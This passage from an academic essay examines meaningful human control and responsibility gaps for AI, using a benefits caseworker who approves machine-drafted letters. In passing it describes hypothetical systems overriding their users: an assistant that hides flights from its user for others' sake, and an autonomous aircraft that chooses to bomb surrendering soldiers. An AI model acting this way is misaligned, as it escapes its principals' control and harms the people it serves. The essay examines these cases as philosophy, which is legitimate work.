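Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong. They describe a commander who seeks an advantage by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. They say both conditions hold, since the weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, and she is clearly culpable. By the same logic, a benefits tool that wrongly refuses people would track the reasons of a manager who bought it to save money.

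Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that this confuses two kinds of reason. A *motivating reason* is what moves someone to act, and a *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Alida takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Veluwenkamp notes that later work on meaningful human control mostly requires systems to track people's intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons. But theories such as Fischer and Ravizza's excuse the addict because he can't respond to the good reasons he has to stop, though he does respond to his motives. If meaningful human control rests on those theories, it too should be about normative reasons.

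For the benefits office this seems right. Late in the day, the caseworker's strongest motive may be to clear her queue, and a tool that tracked that motive would produce drafts that are easy to approve. Kozlovski objects that tracking only normative reasons can make a machine too bossy. If a gambling addict tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund, he has no good reason to go, but it is far from obvious that the car should refuse.

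Veluwenkamp's proposal also makes it harder to say whose reasons a system tracks. Other writers had suggested that the people whose reasons a system tracks control it and are therefore responsible for it. This works only if different people have different reasons. According to classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same moral reason, to bring about the most happiness, so the operator's reasons can't be distinguished from the designer's. Veluwenkamp considers three responses and finds the third most plausible. Defenders of the theory could reject moral views of this kind, they could go back to motivating reasons and give up the support of Fischer and Ravizza, or they could use tracing alone to determine who is responsible and tracking only to determine whether the system behaves as it should.

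That last option works well for both the commander and the caseworker. The commander's weapon does not respond to the normative reasons against the attack, so it fails the tracking condition, but she is responsible because the attack traces back to her. The family's entitlement to benefits is a reason for the caseworker, her manager and the vendor alike to keep paying them, so it shows that the letter was wrong but not which of them should answer for it.

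A person usually has many reasons for the same act. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, whose work Veluwenkamp and Kozlovski both discuss, order these reasons by how close they are to the act. A driver whose car steers right may want to leave the motorway, to get home, to be in bed early and to do well at her job. The intention to steer is a near (or "proximal") reason, and the plan to get home safely is a more distant one. They suggest, as a simple rule, that the car act on the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. In their example, Lucy asks to drive her car herself and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes back control, because her wish to drive now conflicts with the more distant aim of safety.

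The caseworker's near reason is to finish the file in three minutes, and a more distant one is to pay people what the law entitles them to. Under the rule, the near reason should give way to the distant one when they conflict. But an agency's long-term plan to cut spending is also a distant reason, and the rule gives no basis for stopping that plan from overriding the family's claim. Somebody must first decide which distant reasons are relevant. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept this and say that reasonable people may disagree about the choice.

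### When reasons do not settle the matter

Kozlovski's main objection is that the relevant reasons often don't determine a single option. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither need be better, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Ranking reasons by score doesn't help, because a score assumes a common unit that may not exist. Kozlovski thinks it would be plainly absurd for software to calculate the ideal response to a mutiny over unpaid wages.

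This makes tracing harder as well. In an example that Kozlovski takes from Baum and colleagues, a personnel manager called Herbert rejects an applicant, April, because an accredited hiring tool recommends it. The tool is biased against Black women, but it gives no reasons, and Herbert has good grounds to trust it. Baum and colleagues conclude that he did not know enough to be directly responsible for the discrimination. Kozlovski adds that he isn't answerable for it either, because he can only pass on the tool's verdict like a messenger. (On Kiener's account he could still take on a duty to explain, though he would have little to tell April.)

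Making the tool give its reasons does not always solve the problem. Suppose a tool recommends giving an organ to patient A and mentions A's age. If there were equally good reasons to choose patient B, the doctor still can't tell B's family why A came first. She may also be less inclined to challenge the recommendation because it is reasonable, and so end up with a decision that is hardly hers.

Most of the caseworker's files probably have a right answer, because the law sets out who qualifies. But benefit rules use terms such as "good cause" for missing an interview, and two conscientious officials might apply them differently to the same facts. A draft that presents only one answer hides that choice. Some theorists think machines should make no recommendation in such cases. Kozlovski replies that this could make the machines much less useful if such cases are common. The philosopher Ruth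 Chang holds that when neither option is better, a person can give herself a reason for one by committing herself to it. If Chang is right, the caseworker's own decision matters most in these files, and she can make it only if she knows that the file has no single right answer.

### Building for control

Tracking and tracing say little about what an engineer should actually build. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four properties to fill this gap, which Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025), in *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, summarise:

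- The system has explicit moral limits on where it may operate and what it may do there, and it keeps to them.
- The people and the machine have compatible pictures of each other and of the situation.
- The relevant people have both the ability and the authority to control the system.
- Each of the machine's actions has an explicit link to people who are aware of their responsibility.

A benefits agency could meet the first property by barring the tool from drafting any letter that ends a family's benefits. To meet the second, it could show the caseworker which documents the tool had read. She already has the authority to refuse a draft, but with three minutes per file she often lacks the ability. Her signature contributes only to the fourth property. TU Delft's AiTech paper on meaningful human control, published in *AI and Ethics*, adds that no single discipline can achieve any of the four,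 and that a system under meaningful human control may still produce results that society finds unacceptable.

Calvert's framework places the technology and its user at the centre, surrounded by designers, trainers, regulators and society at large, and covers how each can exert control and learn from what happens. People close to the machine improve with experience, while those further away have to make deliberate changes, such as updating the software, retraining users or tightening the rules. When an appeal succeeds, the benefits agency should therefore correct the letter and also inform the people who maintain the tool and those who set the quota.

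Calvert also recommends safeguards in case part of the system fails, which the original theory did not include. The framework is more helpful with tracing than with tracking. For tracing, an agency can chart who controls what and check whether each person has the necessary knowledge. Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to capture, because designers must first define the relevant human reasons for each system and then test whether the system follows them.

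Such charts may not settle who is responsible, either. Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, argues that tracing relies too heavily on who caused an outcome and what they knew. Designers cannot foresee everything, and a tool's design can encourage a user to act in a certain way without forcing her to. Kuilman concludes that tracing also needs normative conditions. The design of the caseworker's tool encourages her to click "approve", and whether she or its designers are responsible for the click depends partly on what each ought to have done.

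Personal AI assistants test the theory in a different way, because they are supposed to act for one person across much of their life. Kuilman and colleagues find it hard even to state the moral limits for a machine that might book flights, answer letters and negotiate a job contract. It is also unclear whether an assistant should follow what its user wants now or what she would want if she were better informed. Following her better-informed wishes might give better results, but she would find the assistant's choices harder to understand, so she might accept a bad one because she assumes that the assistant knows best.

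Their most telling example is an assistant that leaves flights out of its search results because other people's interests outweigh its user's wish to arrive quickly. The assistant might be under meaningful human control without being under the user's control, because the theory requires only that someone is in control. A user who approves each booking may therefore be choosing within limits that other people have set for their own reasons. The caseworker is in a similar position if the agency has designed the drafts to save money.

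### Taking part without being heard

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, argue that people can take part in a decision while their reasons have no effect on it. They discuss NarxCare, a system used in the United States that gives patients a risk score for opioid misuse. Doctors formally decide whether to prescribe. But a doctor who prescribes opioids to a patient with a high score risks legal liability and even losing her licence, so she has a strong incentive to follow the score against her own judgement.

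Patients' reasons can also be left out of the decision. The score reportedly counts how far a patient has travelled to a doctor or pharmacy, which may indicate addiction or only that the patient lives in the countryside. In one study, 20 per cent of the patients flagged for visiting too many doctors and pharmacies had cancer. One woman with endometriosis was discharged from hospital because of a high score, without a chance to explain herself, and it later emerged that her record included medicine for her pet. Patients who expect doctors to disbelieve them may also stop volunteering information. A system can't track reasons it never receives, and Pozzi and Santoni de Sio conclude that meaningful human control requires what philosophers call epistemic justice, which includes giving people's testimony the credibility it deserves.

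*Privilege Under Review* (2026) questions this link, arguing that claims of epistemic injustice in medical AI need demonstrable support and that it is a mistake simply to assume such injustice is incompatible with meaningful human control. The demand for evidence is fair, since a few bad cases do not show how often doctors dismiss patients because of a score. But the point about the doctors' incentives still holds, because it concerns the penalties they face, not whether anyone is prejudiced.

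Pozzi and Santoni de Sio also ask for more than the original tracing condition, which any one person in the design or use of a system could satisfy. In medicine, they say, doctors themselves must have control. Tracing responsibility back to somebody such as a lawmaker is not enough, because lawmakers can't answer for what happens between a particular doctor and patient. If the same is true of benefits, a well-informed manager would not be enough, and the caseworker would need time to hear the family's side and freedom to act on it without breaching her quota.

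## The view that approval can leave a responsibility gap

A caseworker with plenty of time and freedom could still sign a wrong letter without being at fault. Some philosophers think this leaves a responsibility gap if nobody earlier in the process was at fault either.

### The argument from Matthias and Sparrow

Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. The manufacturer tells the operator what the machine will do, and so hands control over to her. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

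This division fails for machines that learn. Matthias describes an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a business meeting at considerable cost. The operator gave no command that caused the delay. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. A machine that learns by trial and error is also bound to make some errors. Even a neural network that has finished learning is hard to check, since its makers cannot read what it has learned and must infer it from tests. Matthias concluded that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

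Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding them as prisoners would be too great a burden. The programmers need not have been negligent, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander who sent the aircraft took a risk, as she would by firing long-range artillery, but Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling. He likens such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to be responsible themselves.

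Applied to machine outputs in general, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she meets the control condition and the knowledge condition.
2. Some machine outputs cause harm that the people who made the machine, and those who decided to use it, could not reasonably have foreseen or prevented.
3. A person who approves such an output may have had no fair way to know that she should refuse it.
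4. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
5. So for some harms caused through machines, there is nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Sparrow adds the moral premise that it is wrong to fight with weapons that typically leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause. He argues that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and that an army that cannot tell them treats its enemies like vermin. Matthias, by contrast, thinks society cannot do without learning machines and wants moral and legal ways to deal with the gap.

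### The person who approves

Both of them considered human approval and doubted that it would solve the problem. In what Matthias calls the "trivial solution", an expert checks every output and takes responsibility for it. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, intended for rural areas with no senior pathologist. He says that if every such machine could come with an expert, nobody would need the machine. That is not always true, because a benefits office has experts and buys the tool to save them time. But the office saves time only if its caseworkers do less work on each file, and some of the work they skip might have shown them that a draft was wrong.

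Matthias also thought supervision fails when the machine has better information than the supervisor, or handles too many variables too fast. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents, which may make hundreds of decisions across a network and would be far slower if someone had to review each one. Sparrow accepted that requiring approval for lethal force would avoid his problem for a while. He expected armies to drop the requirement eventually, because approval takes time and needs a communications link that an enemy can attack. Even a fighter pilot who makes the final decision may depend on software that labels other aircraft as friend or foe. Sparrow asked whether the pilot is still responsible if the label is wrong, and left the question open.

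The caseworker's position suggests an answer. Suppose she catches half of the errors by reading carefully, and the other half show up only in documents she has no time to open. That leaves 117 drafts on an average day, three of them wrong. She can't tell which three, so as far as she can see, each draft has about a 2.6 per cent chance of being wrong. She can refuse the family's letter, but any reason she has for refusing it applies equally to the other 116, and refusing them all would hold up 114 correct decisions.

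She therefore had some control over the letter, but on the stricter reading of the knowledge condition she did not know enough to be blameworthy for it. Matthias would probably agree, since he says that statistics on how often lifts perform well do not help settle who is responsible when one fails. *Don't blame me* (2026), a paper on human oversight, applies the same two conditions to overseers. It recommends telling them clearly what they are responsible for, partly so that they do not become scapegoats.

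Someone may still be to blame for the family's loss. If the three-minute limit was obviously too short for opening the documents, whoever chose it is at fault and there is no gap. A more convincing case of a gap would be an agency that tested the tool properly, gave its caseworkers enough time, and then met a kind of error that nobody had reason to look for. Such cases can surely happen, but how common they are depends on how often organisations take that much care.

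People who hold the other views have to reject some step of the argument. Champagne and Tonkens must deny premise 1, because they think accepting blame in advance can replace control. Kiener can accept the whole argument about blame, but he denies that if nobody is to blame for a harm, nobody is answerable for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can say that premise 2 is true only of systems that lack meaningful human control.

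Those who think there is no gap must deny premise 2 or 3, for example by saying that anyone who knowingly uses a fallible machine knows enough. Those who accept the gap but do not think it is the real problem must reject Sparrow's moral premise. People who think approval mostly shifts blame can accept premise 3 but usually reject premise 2, because they believe that those who built, bought and scheduled the system could have prevented the harm. Matthias later suggested something similar when he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple. Premise 4 is the least disputed, though The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* questions whether machines are unsuitable for punishment.

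### Wanting someone to punish

People may want to blame someone even when nobody deserves it. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, cites psychological experiments suggesting that people want punishment to match how blameworthy the wrongdoer was, rather than to deter others. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look for a culprit. But robots lack the mental capacities needed to deserve punishment, and their makers will often have been neither reckless nor grossly negligent. Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap.

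Danaher distinguishes the retribution gap from a gap in compensation, which the law could fill more easily with strict liability or an insurance fund. A strict retributivist might reply that nothing is missing, because nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher grants this, but he is concerned that people will want to punish someone even when nobody deserves it, which could lead them to punish a scapegoat.

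Danaher was writing about manufacturers and programmers, whose large teams make it hard to single anyone out. A person who approved the output is much easier to identify. *In the loop, out of sync* reports experiments in which participants read about an AI triage tool that wrongly gave a patient low priority, and the patient died. One experiment, with 520 participants, varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. When it did not, participants held the hospital's board and IT staff somewhat more responsible, but their ratings of the nurse who operated the tool hardly changed.

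In a smaller experiment, participants rated the nurse as much less responsible if the system ran without human oversight. Whether she had to authorise each decision or only stepped in when necessary made little difference. Their ratings were not necessarily unfair to her, since tracking or tracing can fail through no fault of the operator and without changing what she did. But the results suggest that improving or weakening the system behind the caseworker may have little effect on how much the public blames her.

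### Four gaps and one signature

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias and Sparrow described only one of four gaps. They call it the culpability gap, in which something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. A crash involving an automated car may depend on its driver, its manufacturer, several software suppliers, a licensing agency and data from other drivers, even though no one involved could have predicted it. Large bureaucracies produced such cases long before AI. A signature doesn't put anyone at fault, so it can't close this gap, but it may hide the gap by giving people someone to blame.

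A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain to one another why they acted as they did. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who uses an AI system for a diagnosis and cannot tell the patient what the diagnosis was based on. A signature closes this gap only if the person who signed has reasons to give.

Public bodies also have a duty to explain their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them. Officials who dealt with citizens directly used to have much of the discretion in individual cases. Automation has moved a good deal of it to the people who turn the law into software and analyse the data, often in private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors who could not or would not explain mistakes in the systems some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. The caseworker's signature does almost nothing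 to close this public accountability gap. It may even widen it by suggesting that she still has the discretion, when the people who wrote the tool's rules should be explaining themselves.

The last of the four, the active responsibility gap, concerns preventing harm. People who build or use AI may not realise that they have a duty to prevent the harm it could do, or may lack the ability or will to carry out that duty. Soldiers, for instance, may know the laws of war but have too little training with a new weapon, or be unable to resist pressure from their superiors to misuse it. Requiring a signature could help people recognise their duty, because a caseworker who has to sign a letter is more likely to see it as her concern, but it does not give her the training or time to act on that concern.

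### Who is speaking in a machine-written letter

The letter also contains statements to the family, which raise a separate difficulty. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, points out that a speaker normally takes on a commitment to a particular person. Someone who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays owes that friend the truth and a good reason for believing it. Someone who promises to mow a neighbour's lawn owes it to the neighbour, who can complain about a broken promise in a way that passers-by cannot. By contrast, the whole community may blame a driver for a careless crash.

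Chatbot output is hard to describe without words like "statement" and "promise", yet a chatbot does not seem able to owe anybody anything. The usual solution is to treat the chatbot as a proxy through which a company or its engineers speak. Löhr accepts this for simple purchases. If a customer orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and gets socks, Amazon owes the customer an apology.

But Löhr also imagines a later Alexa that keeps learning from its user. It promises to buy a new product as soon as it goes on sale, and then doesn't. Amazon's technicians find no defect, and the manual had warned that the device would make mistakes while it learned. Löhr argues that Amazon is not responsible for that particular promise, so nobody has the commitment it seemed to create. We must then either extend the idea of responsibility to some chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that they do not really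 speak and that we have no words for what they do. The academic lecture *Responsibility gaps meet Wittgenstein* instead describes one practice in which a chatbot's output counts as speech and another in which it does not, and treats neither as more correct.

The Alexa example is inconclusive because someone can have an excuse for breaking a promise and still have made it. A friend who promises to buy you a ticket and then falls ill has a good excuse, but she still owes you an explanation. Amazon might similarly have an excuse and still owe its customer something. Löhr's argument is strongest where nobody at the company saw the sentence or agreed to stand by it.

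Approval changes that. Suppose the family reads in a chatbot's answer on the agency's website that they have 60 days to appeal, when they have only 30. No official approved that answer. If the same mistake is in the letter the caseworker approved, she has told them so herself and owes them a correction. This is true even if she doesn't treat the tool as her proxy, because she could have read the words and changed them before they went out.

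A signature can therefore close Löhr's gap if the signer has read the text and is in a position to make its commitments. If the draft promises a review within two weeks and the caseworker has no say over reviews, she cannot make that promise good by signing. It is harder still to make an apology good by signing it. *Beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, and one that a caseworker passes on unread is probably not much better.

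### What she would need to know to vouch for it

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that if a machine cannot be responsible for what it says, it cannot assert anything. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking responsibility for backing it up and accepting what follows from it. A two-year-old who calmly announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab his favourite toy and run, doesn't understand what he is saying. A parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red" at red things isn't making a claim either. Someone who knows that the parrot is reliable can still infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor. But she is relying on her own judgement about the parrot, and she can't blame the parrot if she is wrong.

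Sparrow and Flenady say the same of AI, whose outputs they call "evidentially worthless" unless a person vouches for them. This seems too strong, given what they concede about the parrot. A tool that is right 95 per cent of the time gives anyone who knows its record good reason to expect a particular draft to be right. But the tool cannot justify the draft. A caseworker who can only point to the machine's output has offered an excuse for herself without justifying the decision.

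An online forum essay, *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), reaches a similar conclusion about publishing a language model's text as if a person had written it. Readers want writers to stake their reputation on what they say and to answer follow-up questions, but a model's sentence "is said by no one, to no one, for no reason". The essay argues that people who post surprising generated text without investigating it don't know enough to post it, and that those who have investigated it could write something better. Even if language models turned out to have minds, their text would not be the poster's testimony.

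Much of this does not apply to official letters. People don't read a benefits decision to find out how the caseworker thinks, and an official can honestly sign a standard letter that someone else wrote. Even by the essay's account, the objection weakens as a person changes more of the text. But the requirement that somebody stand behind the words and answer questions about them does apply to the caseworker. When she adopts the draft, it becomes a claim that a person makes and has to defend.

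What she needs to know depends on what she is claiming. According to Sparrow and Flenady, someone who vouches for a machine usually needs a way to tell whether it is working properly. The people who rely on her must also regard her as qualified, perhaps because she belongs to a professional body or has a record of good judgement. She need not understand how the machine works, and it may be enough that she has seen it perform reliably over time. By this standard, an experienced caseworker could vouch for the tool in general by telling a colleague that its drafts are usually right.

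The letter makes a much more specific claim, such as that this family lost its benefits because its income in March was over the limit. The tool's general record doesn't give the family a reason they could check or dispute. To vouch for the claim, the caseworker would need to have seen the March payslips and to know the limit and any exceptions to it. Knowing where the tool tends to go wrong would also help her decide which documents to open.

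Sparrow and Flenady warn that it may be unjust to hold people to claims they could not vouch for, and the caseworker, who has three minutes per file, is often in that position. She could still sign honestly if the letter said what she had and had not checked. The family would then know which part of the decision no person had looked at.

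## The view that there is no gap, or that the gap is not the problem

If Matthias and Sparrow are right, a family could lose its benefits through an error for which nobody deserves blame. Some philosophers reply that somebody is responsible even in such cases. Others think the family needs something other than blame, or that people are sometimes better off with a responsibility gap.

### Responsible for the risk

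The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich accepts that responsibility requires control, but denies that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon lacks it. He says a person controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about and it would not happen without that order. Both conditions must hold in all relevantly similar situations. A commander who sends an aircraft to patrol a region does not control whether it bombs a particular column of soldiers, because in slightly different circumstances it might have bombed others or nobody. But she does control whether anyone in the region faces that risk. Himmelreich therefore rejects the premise that the people who decided to use the machine could not have prevented the harm.

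Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer whose machine picks one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which of them dies, but that hardly excuses him. He does want someone to die, though, while the commander may mean well. Himmelreich's other example is closer to her position: the head of a mountain rescue team orders a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. Even if the order was right, it is reasonable to ask the head of the team to justify the risk. Himmelreich concludes that the commander is answerable for taking a risk, though not for the bombing as such, and that whether she is also to blame depends on how carefully she decided.

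Himmelreich also likens autonomous weapons to soldiers under a commander's orders. Spadaro, in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, objects that the law on commanders' responsibility presupposes a relationship between people, and that control over a weapon is of a different kind. This objection is a problem for anyone who wants to prosecute the commander under that law, but Himmelreich's definition of control does not depend on the comparison.

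In the benefits office, the manager who authorised the tool is in the commander's position. He controls whether families face a five per cent risk of a wrong draft, but not which families get one. The caseworker controls each letter but does not know which ones are wrong. Himmelreich thinks a commander probably knows enough if she can foresee that mistakes will happen, which is close to the looser reading of the knowledge condition. By that standard, the caseworker also knows enough to be responsible for the risk.

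*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* rejects a different premise, that responsibility requires control over events once they are under way. A man with epilepsy goes for a drive, has a seizure and seriously injures a cyclist. He could not steer during the seizure, but he is responsible because he knew it might happen and chose to drive. Similarly, an officer who arms a child soldier is responsible if the child kills civilians. Sparrow had used child soldiers to make nearly the opposite point. People who use self-driving cars or autonomous weapons know, or should know, what kinds of accident can happen. The chapter argues that if they weigh the risk and go ahead, they are candidates for punishment if such an accident happens. A paper from HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, likewise holds that a self-learning weapon's unpredictability leaves no moral gap, though there may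 be a legal one.

The epilepsy example does not fully support the chapter's argument. The driver had control when he got into the car, so he could be responsible because of that decision, as a drunk driver is. His responsibility also depends on how reasonable the risk was. If he had gone years without a seizure and his doctor had cleared him to drive, many people would hesitate to blame him. A caseworker whose employer requires her to use a well-tested tool is more like the driver whose doctor cleared him.

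The chapter concedes that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm, but denies that this must be a moral tragedy. If punishment is meant to prevent a repeat, a programmer may be able to do that by repairing the software. If it is meant to affirm the victim's worth, there are other ways to do so, such as a funeral. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks that only punishment can serve these aims. But a family that has wrongly lost its benefits will probably want somebody at the agency to admit the mistake, not just repair the software.

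### When there is nobody to blame

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Tigard denies that AI creates a gap. Danaher summarises the argument as a dilemma in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). If responsibility traces back to a person, there is no gap. If it does not, and the machine is not a fitting target either, then demanding that somebody be responsible was a mistake, and there is still no gap. Tigard could therefore accept every premise about a particular harm and still deny that it leaves a gap. He also suggests, more controversially, that some kinds of responsibility might suit some machines, which would cast doubt on the premise that machines cannot be responsible. *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), an essay on the Uehiro Centre's blog, had used a similar dilemma against Sparrow's argument.

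Kiener points out that a gap has two parts, an absence of responsibility and a need for it. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but there is no gap because nobody needs to be. Tigard's argument shows that a demand for blame can be mistaken, but the family may still have a legitimate claim to something else, such as an explanation. *Responsibility gaps and technology* connects this debate to an older one about how much "reactive attitudes" such as resentment should count in a theory of responsibility. Tigard is right if the family's resentment is only anger looking for someone to blame, but he dismisses it too quickly if it is a sign that someone owes them something.

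Peter Königs puts the burden of proof on those who believe in the gap. He asks them to say more precisely when one occurs, and why anyone should worry if it does. His second question challenges Sparrow's premise that it is wrong to use machines that leave nobody responsible.

Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, offers one answer to Königs while agreeing that there is no gap in blame. On this view, partial or indirect control is enough for blameworthiness, and some harms are simply accidents. But people who rely heavily on AI may stop seeing its results as their own, and may then neither explain them nor feel any duty to prevent bad ones. The caseworker may think of the letters as the tool's work by her hundredth draft. If she does, proof that she was responsible for them all along would not make her more careful with the next one.

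### Answerable without fault

Kiener argues that when AI causes harm, the problem is usually that too many people are responsible. In *AI and Responsibility* (2025), he proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. She can be answerable without being at fault and without first accepting responsibility, which his earlier proposal required.

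Kiener's main example is Williams's lorry driver, who took every reasonable precaution and still hit a child. Williams used the case to describe "agent-regret", the particular sorrow of someone whose own action did the harm. Kiener asks what the driver owes the child's parents. Everyone who drives has a duty to guard against hitting people. If this driver told the parents that it was bad luck and nothing to do with him, he would disrespect them and so harm them further. They are entitled to ask him to acknowledge his part, describe the care he took and assure them that he respects other people's rights. The driver's answer can be short, but he owes it even if they already know what happened.

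Kiener argues that the driver can still owe something after carrying out his duty to take precautions. He draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not "evaporate" when someone fails to act on it, even if the failure was justified. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today, and didn't, should take them tomorrow, make it up to them some other way, or at least apologise. Unlike the parent, the driver did what he had a duty to do. Kiener replies that the precautions were meant to keep people safe and did not, so there is still a next best thing for him to do, which includes answering to the family.

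Kiener calls this an inference to the best explanation, not a conclusive argument. David Shoemaker, who also writes about answerability, denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about his judgement. The driver endorses no reason for hitting the child and has no cause to drive differently in future. Someone could agree with Shoemaker and still think the driver should speak to the parents. They would disagree with Kiener only about whether doing so is a form of responsibility or ordinary decency.

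Harms involving AI usually have several causes. Kiener imagines Carol, whose software makes a car speed up when the road looks clear but sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes, though neither the software nor the tyres would have caused this alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash. He follows Michael Zimmerman in denying that responsibility is like a pie, where each extra person leaves less for the others. A smaller contribution may weaken someone's duty to answer but does not remove it.

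People's duties to guard against harm depend on their role. Engineers should build in fail-safes, testers should try out unusual conditions, and regulators should keep safety rules up to date. Users should stay within the system's prescribed limits and be ready to take over. If the system then causes the kind of harm they were supposed to guard against, everyone whose work contributed to that harm is answerable for it.

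The caseworker meets both of Kiener's conditions, because her approval helped cause the family's loss and it is her job to guard against wrongful refusals. She is answerable even if she did everything she could in three minutes, signed unwillingly, or isn't named on the agency's letter. But the same reasoning applies to the tool's engineers and testers, the official who approved the contract and the manager who set the quota.

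### Too many people to ask

Kiener sees a new dilemma here, because holding all these people answerable is impractical and singling out a few is arbitrary and unjust. In the benefits office, the letter singles out the caseworker by default, because the family has no other name.

Kiener now argues that someone who takes responsibility was already answerable, but that by volunteering she lets others hold her answerable without treating her unjustly. He also suggests that it may be appropriate to approach those with more responsibility first. Neither idea helps a family that cannot see who did what, and a caseworker whose employer puts her name on every letter has not volunteered. An agency could do better by having one office collect explanations from the vendor, the managers and the caseworker. The family would then have one place to ask, and no single person would have to answer for everyone's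 work.

Kiener also claims that once there is a fair and workable practice of answering for harm, it is unclear why anyone would still need blame, except where the answers reveal that somebody was at fault. Such a practice would give many victims much of what they want. Sparrow thought relatives of the war dead were owed an explanation, for example, and someone who is not to blame can give one. The practice would not satisfy people who want to see the wrongdoer suffer, but nobody deserves to suffer if nobody was at fault.

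Even when no one was at fault, the answers may be hard to accept. The engineer, the tester and the caseworker could each truthfully tell the family that they did their best, and the family would still be without money until someone corrected the decision. And if the manager knew that three minutes was too short, an explanation would not be enough. By blaming him, the family would be saying that he wronged them. Kiener allows for blame in such a case, so answerability can replace blame only when no one was at fault. The family usually cannot know whether anyone was at fault until they have heard the answers.

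### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue in *Artificial agents* that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. They define such a gap as a case in which a machine or an organisation does something for which blame is fitting, but it is impossible to blame any human for it. They reason that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So wherever blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, and there is no gap.

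This argument works only against gaps as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define them, and they accept that there are other useful definitions. Someone who believes in gaps can instead say, without contradiction, that a harm occurred, that people had good reason to want someone to be responsible for it, and that nobody was.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also explain why people see gaps where there are none. Some harms are accidents for which nobody is to blame. In other cases the blame lies with *enablers*, the people who design, manage or regulate a system, rather than with the operators who work with it directly. In one example, a factory's safety officers and managers fail to put crucial safety measures in place, and a machine breaks down and injures a worker. The operators have an excuse, but the enablers are indirectly to blame.

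Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say it is also a mistake to ask how much blame a person would have deserved for the same act. Sparrow had remarked that a person who bombed surrendering soldiers would immediately face a war crimes charge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think a machine is more like a young child, who is not to blame for the harm it does. The comparison still leaves a question about responsibility, since people may ask whether the child's parents should have prevented the harm.

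On this view, people should worry about *control gaps*. An agent has a control gap if its actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have, or should imitate if it is not a moral agent. The test is whether the agent exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has a control gap, but a careful driver who crashes because the sun dazzled her does not. A machine's enablers have a duty to close its control gaps. They could do so by turning the machine into a moral agent, giving its operators meaningful human control, adding safety barriers or restricting where people use it.

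Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that bad management can pressure operators into making mistakes for which they have an excuse. They treat blameless operators and blameworthy enablers as a sign, though not proof, that an organisation has a control gap. If the caseworker's quota made careful review impossible, she has an excuse, and attention turns to whoever set the quota.

A control gap can exist before anything has gone wrong, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say it results from a failure by the enablers, who are in principle to blame. It therefore differs from a responsibility gap, which was supposed to leave nobody to blame. But there may still be nobody to blame if a tool wrongly refuses far more claims than anyone would accept and no reasonable test would have revealed this. The risk is unacceptable, so there is a control gap, yet the enablers seem to have a good excuse. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks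 could still say, correctly, that the agency must fix the tool. That would protect later families, but it wouldn't settle who should answer for the loss this family has already suffered.

### Gaps worth having

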